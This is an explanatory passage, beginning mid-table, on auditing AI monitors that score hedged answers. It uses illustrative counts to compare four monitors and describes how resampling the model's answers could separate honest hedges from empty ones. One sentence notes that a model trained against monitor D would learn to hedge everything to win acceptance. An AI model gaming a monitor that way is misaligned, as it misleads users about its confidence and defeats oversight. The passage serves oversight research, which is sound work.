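| D | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

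Monitor A penalizes hedges whether the answer is right or wrong. This doesn't show in its overall accuracy, because it judges 32 of the 40 plain answers correctly and also 32 of the 40 hedged ones. Monitor B ignores hedges. Monitor C penalizes a wrong answer less if it is hedged, but hedging doesn't affect how it scores right answers. Monitor D accepts almost any answer that contains a hedge, so a model trained against it would learn to hedge everything.

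Forty answers are enough to illustrate the method but not to prove a bias. If monitor A changed its verdict on only four correct answers, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. A real audit would need a few hundred answers and repeated tests with different hedges and languages.

Even monitor C may be unable to tell honest hedges from empty ones, because the test so far says nothing about the model's confidence. For that, the developer needs to sample the model again and sort the answers by how consistently it gives them. Suppose the model repeats 20 of its answers every time and another 20 only about half of the time. A monitor that recognizes honest hedging should score the consistent answers lower when they contain "I'm not sure" and the inconsistent ones higher:

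| Answers flagged | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Model repeats the answer every time | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Model repeats the answer half of the time | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

A monitor that is given only the question and one answer has almost no way to produce this pattern, because one answer doesn't show how the model would respond if asked again. The monitor would need the extra samples or access to the model's internal activity. Outside auditors who have only a log of finished answers face the same limit. They can check whether a monitor penalizes hedging, but not whether the hedges it penalizes are empty.
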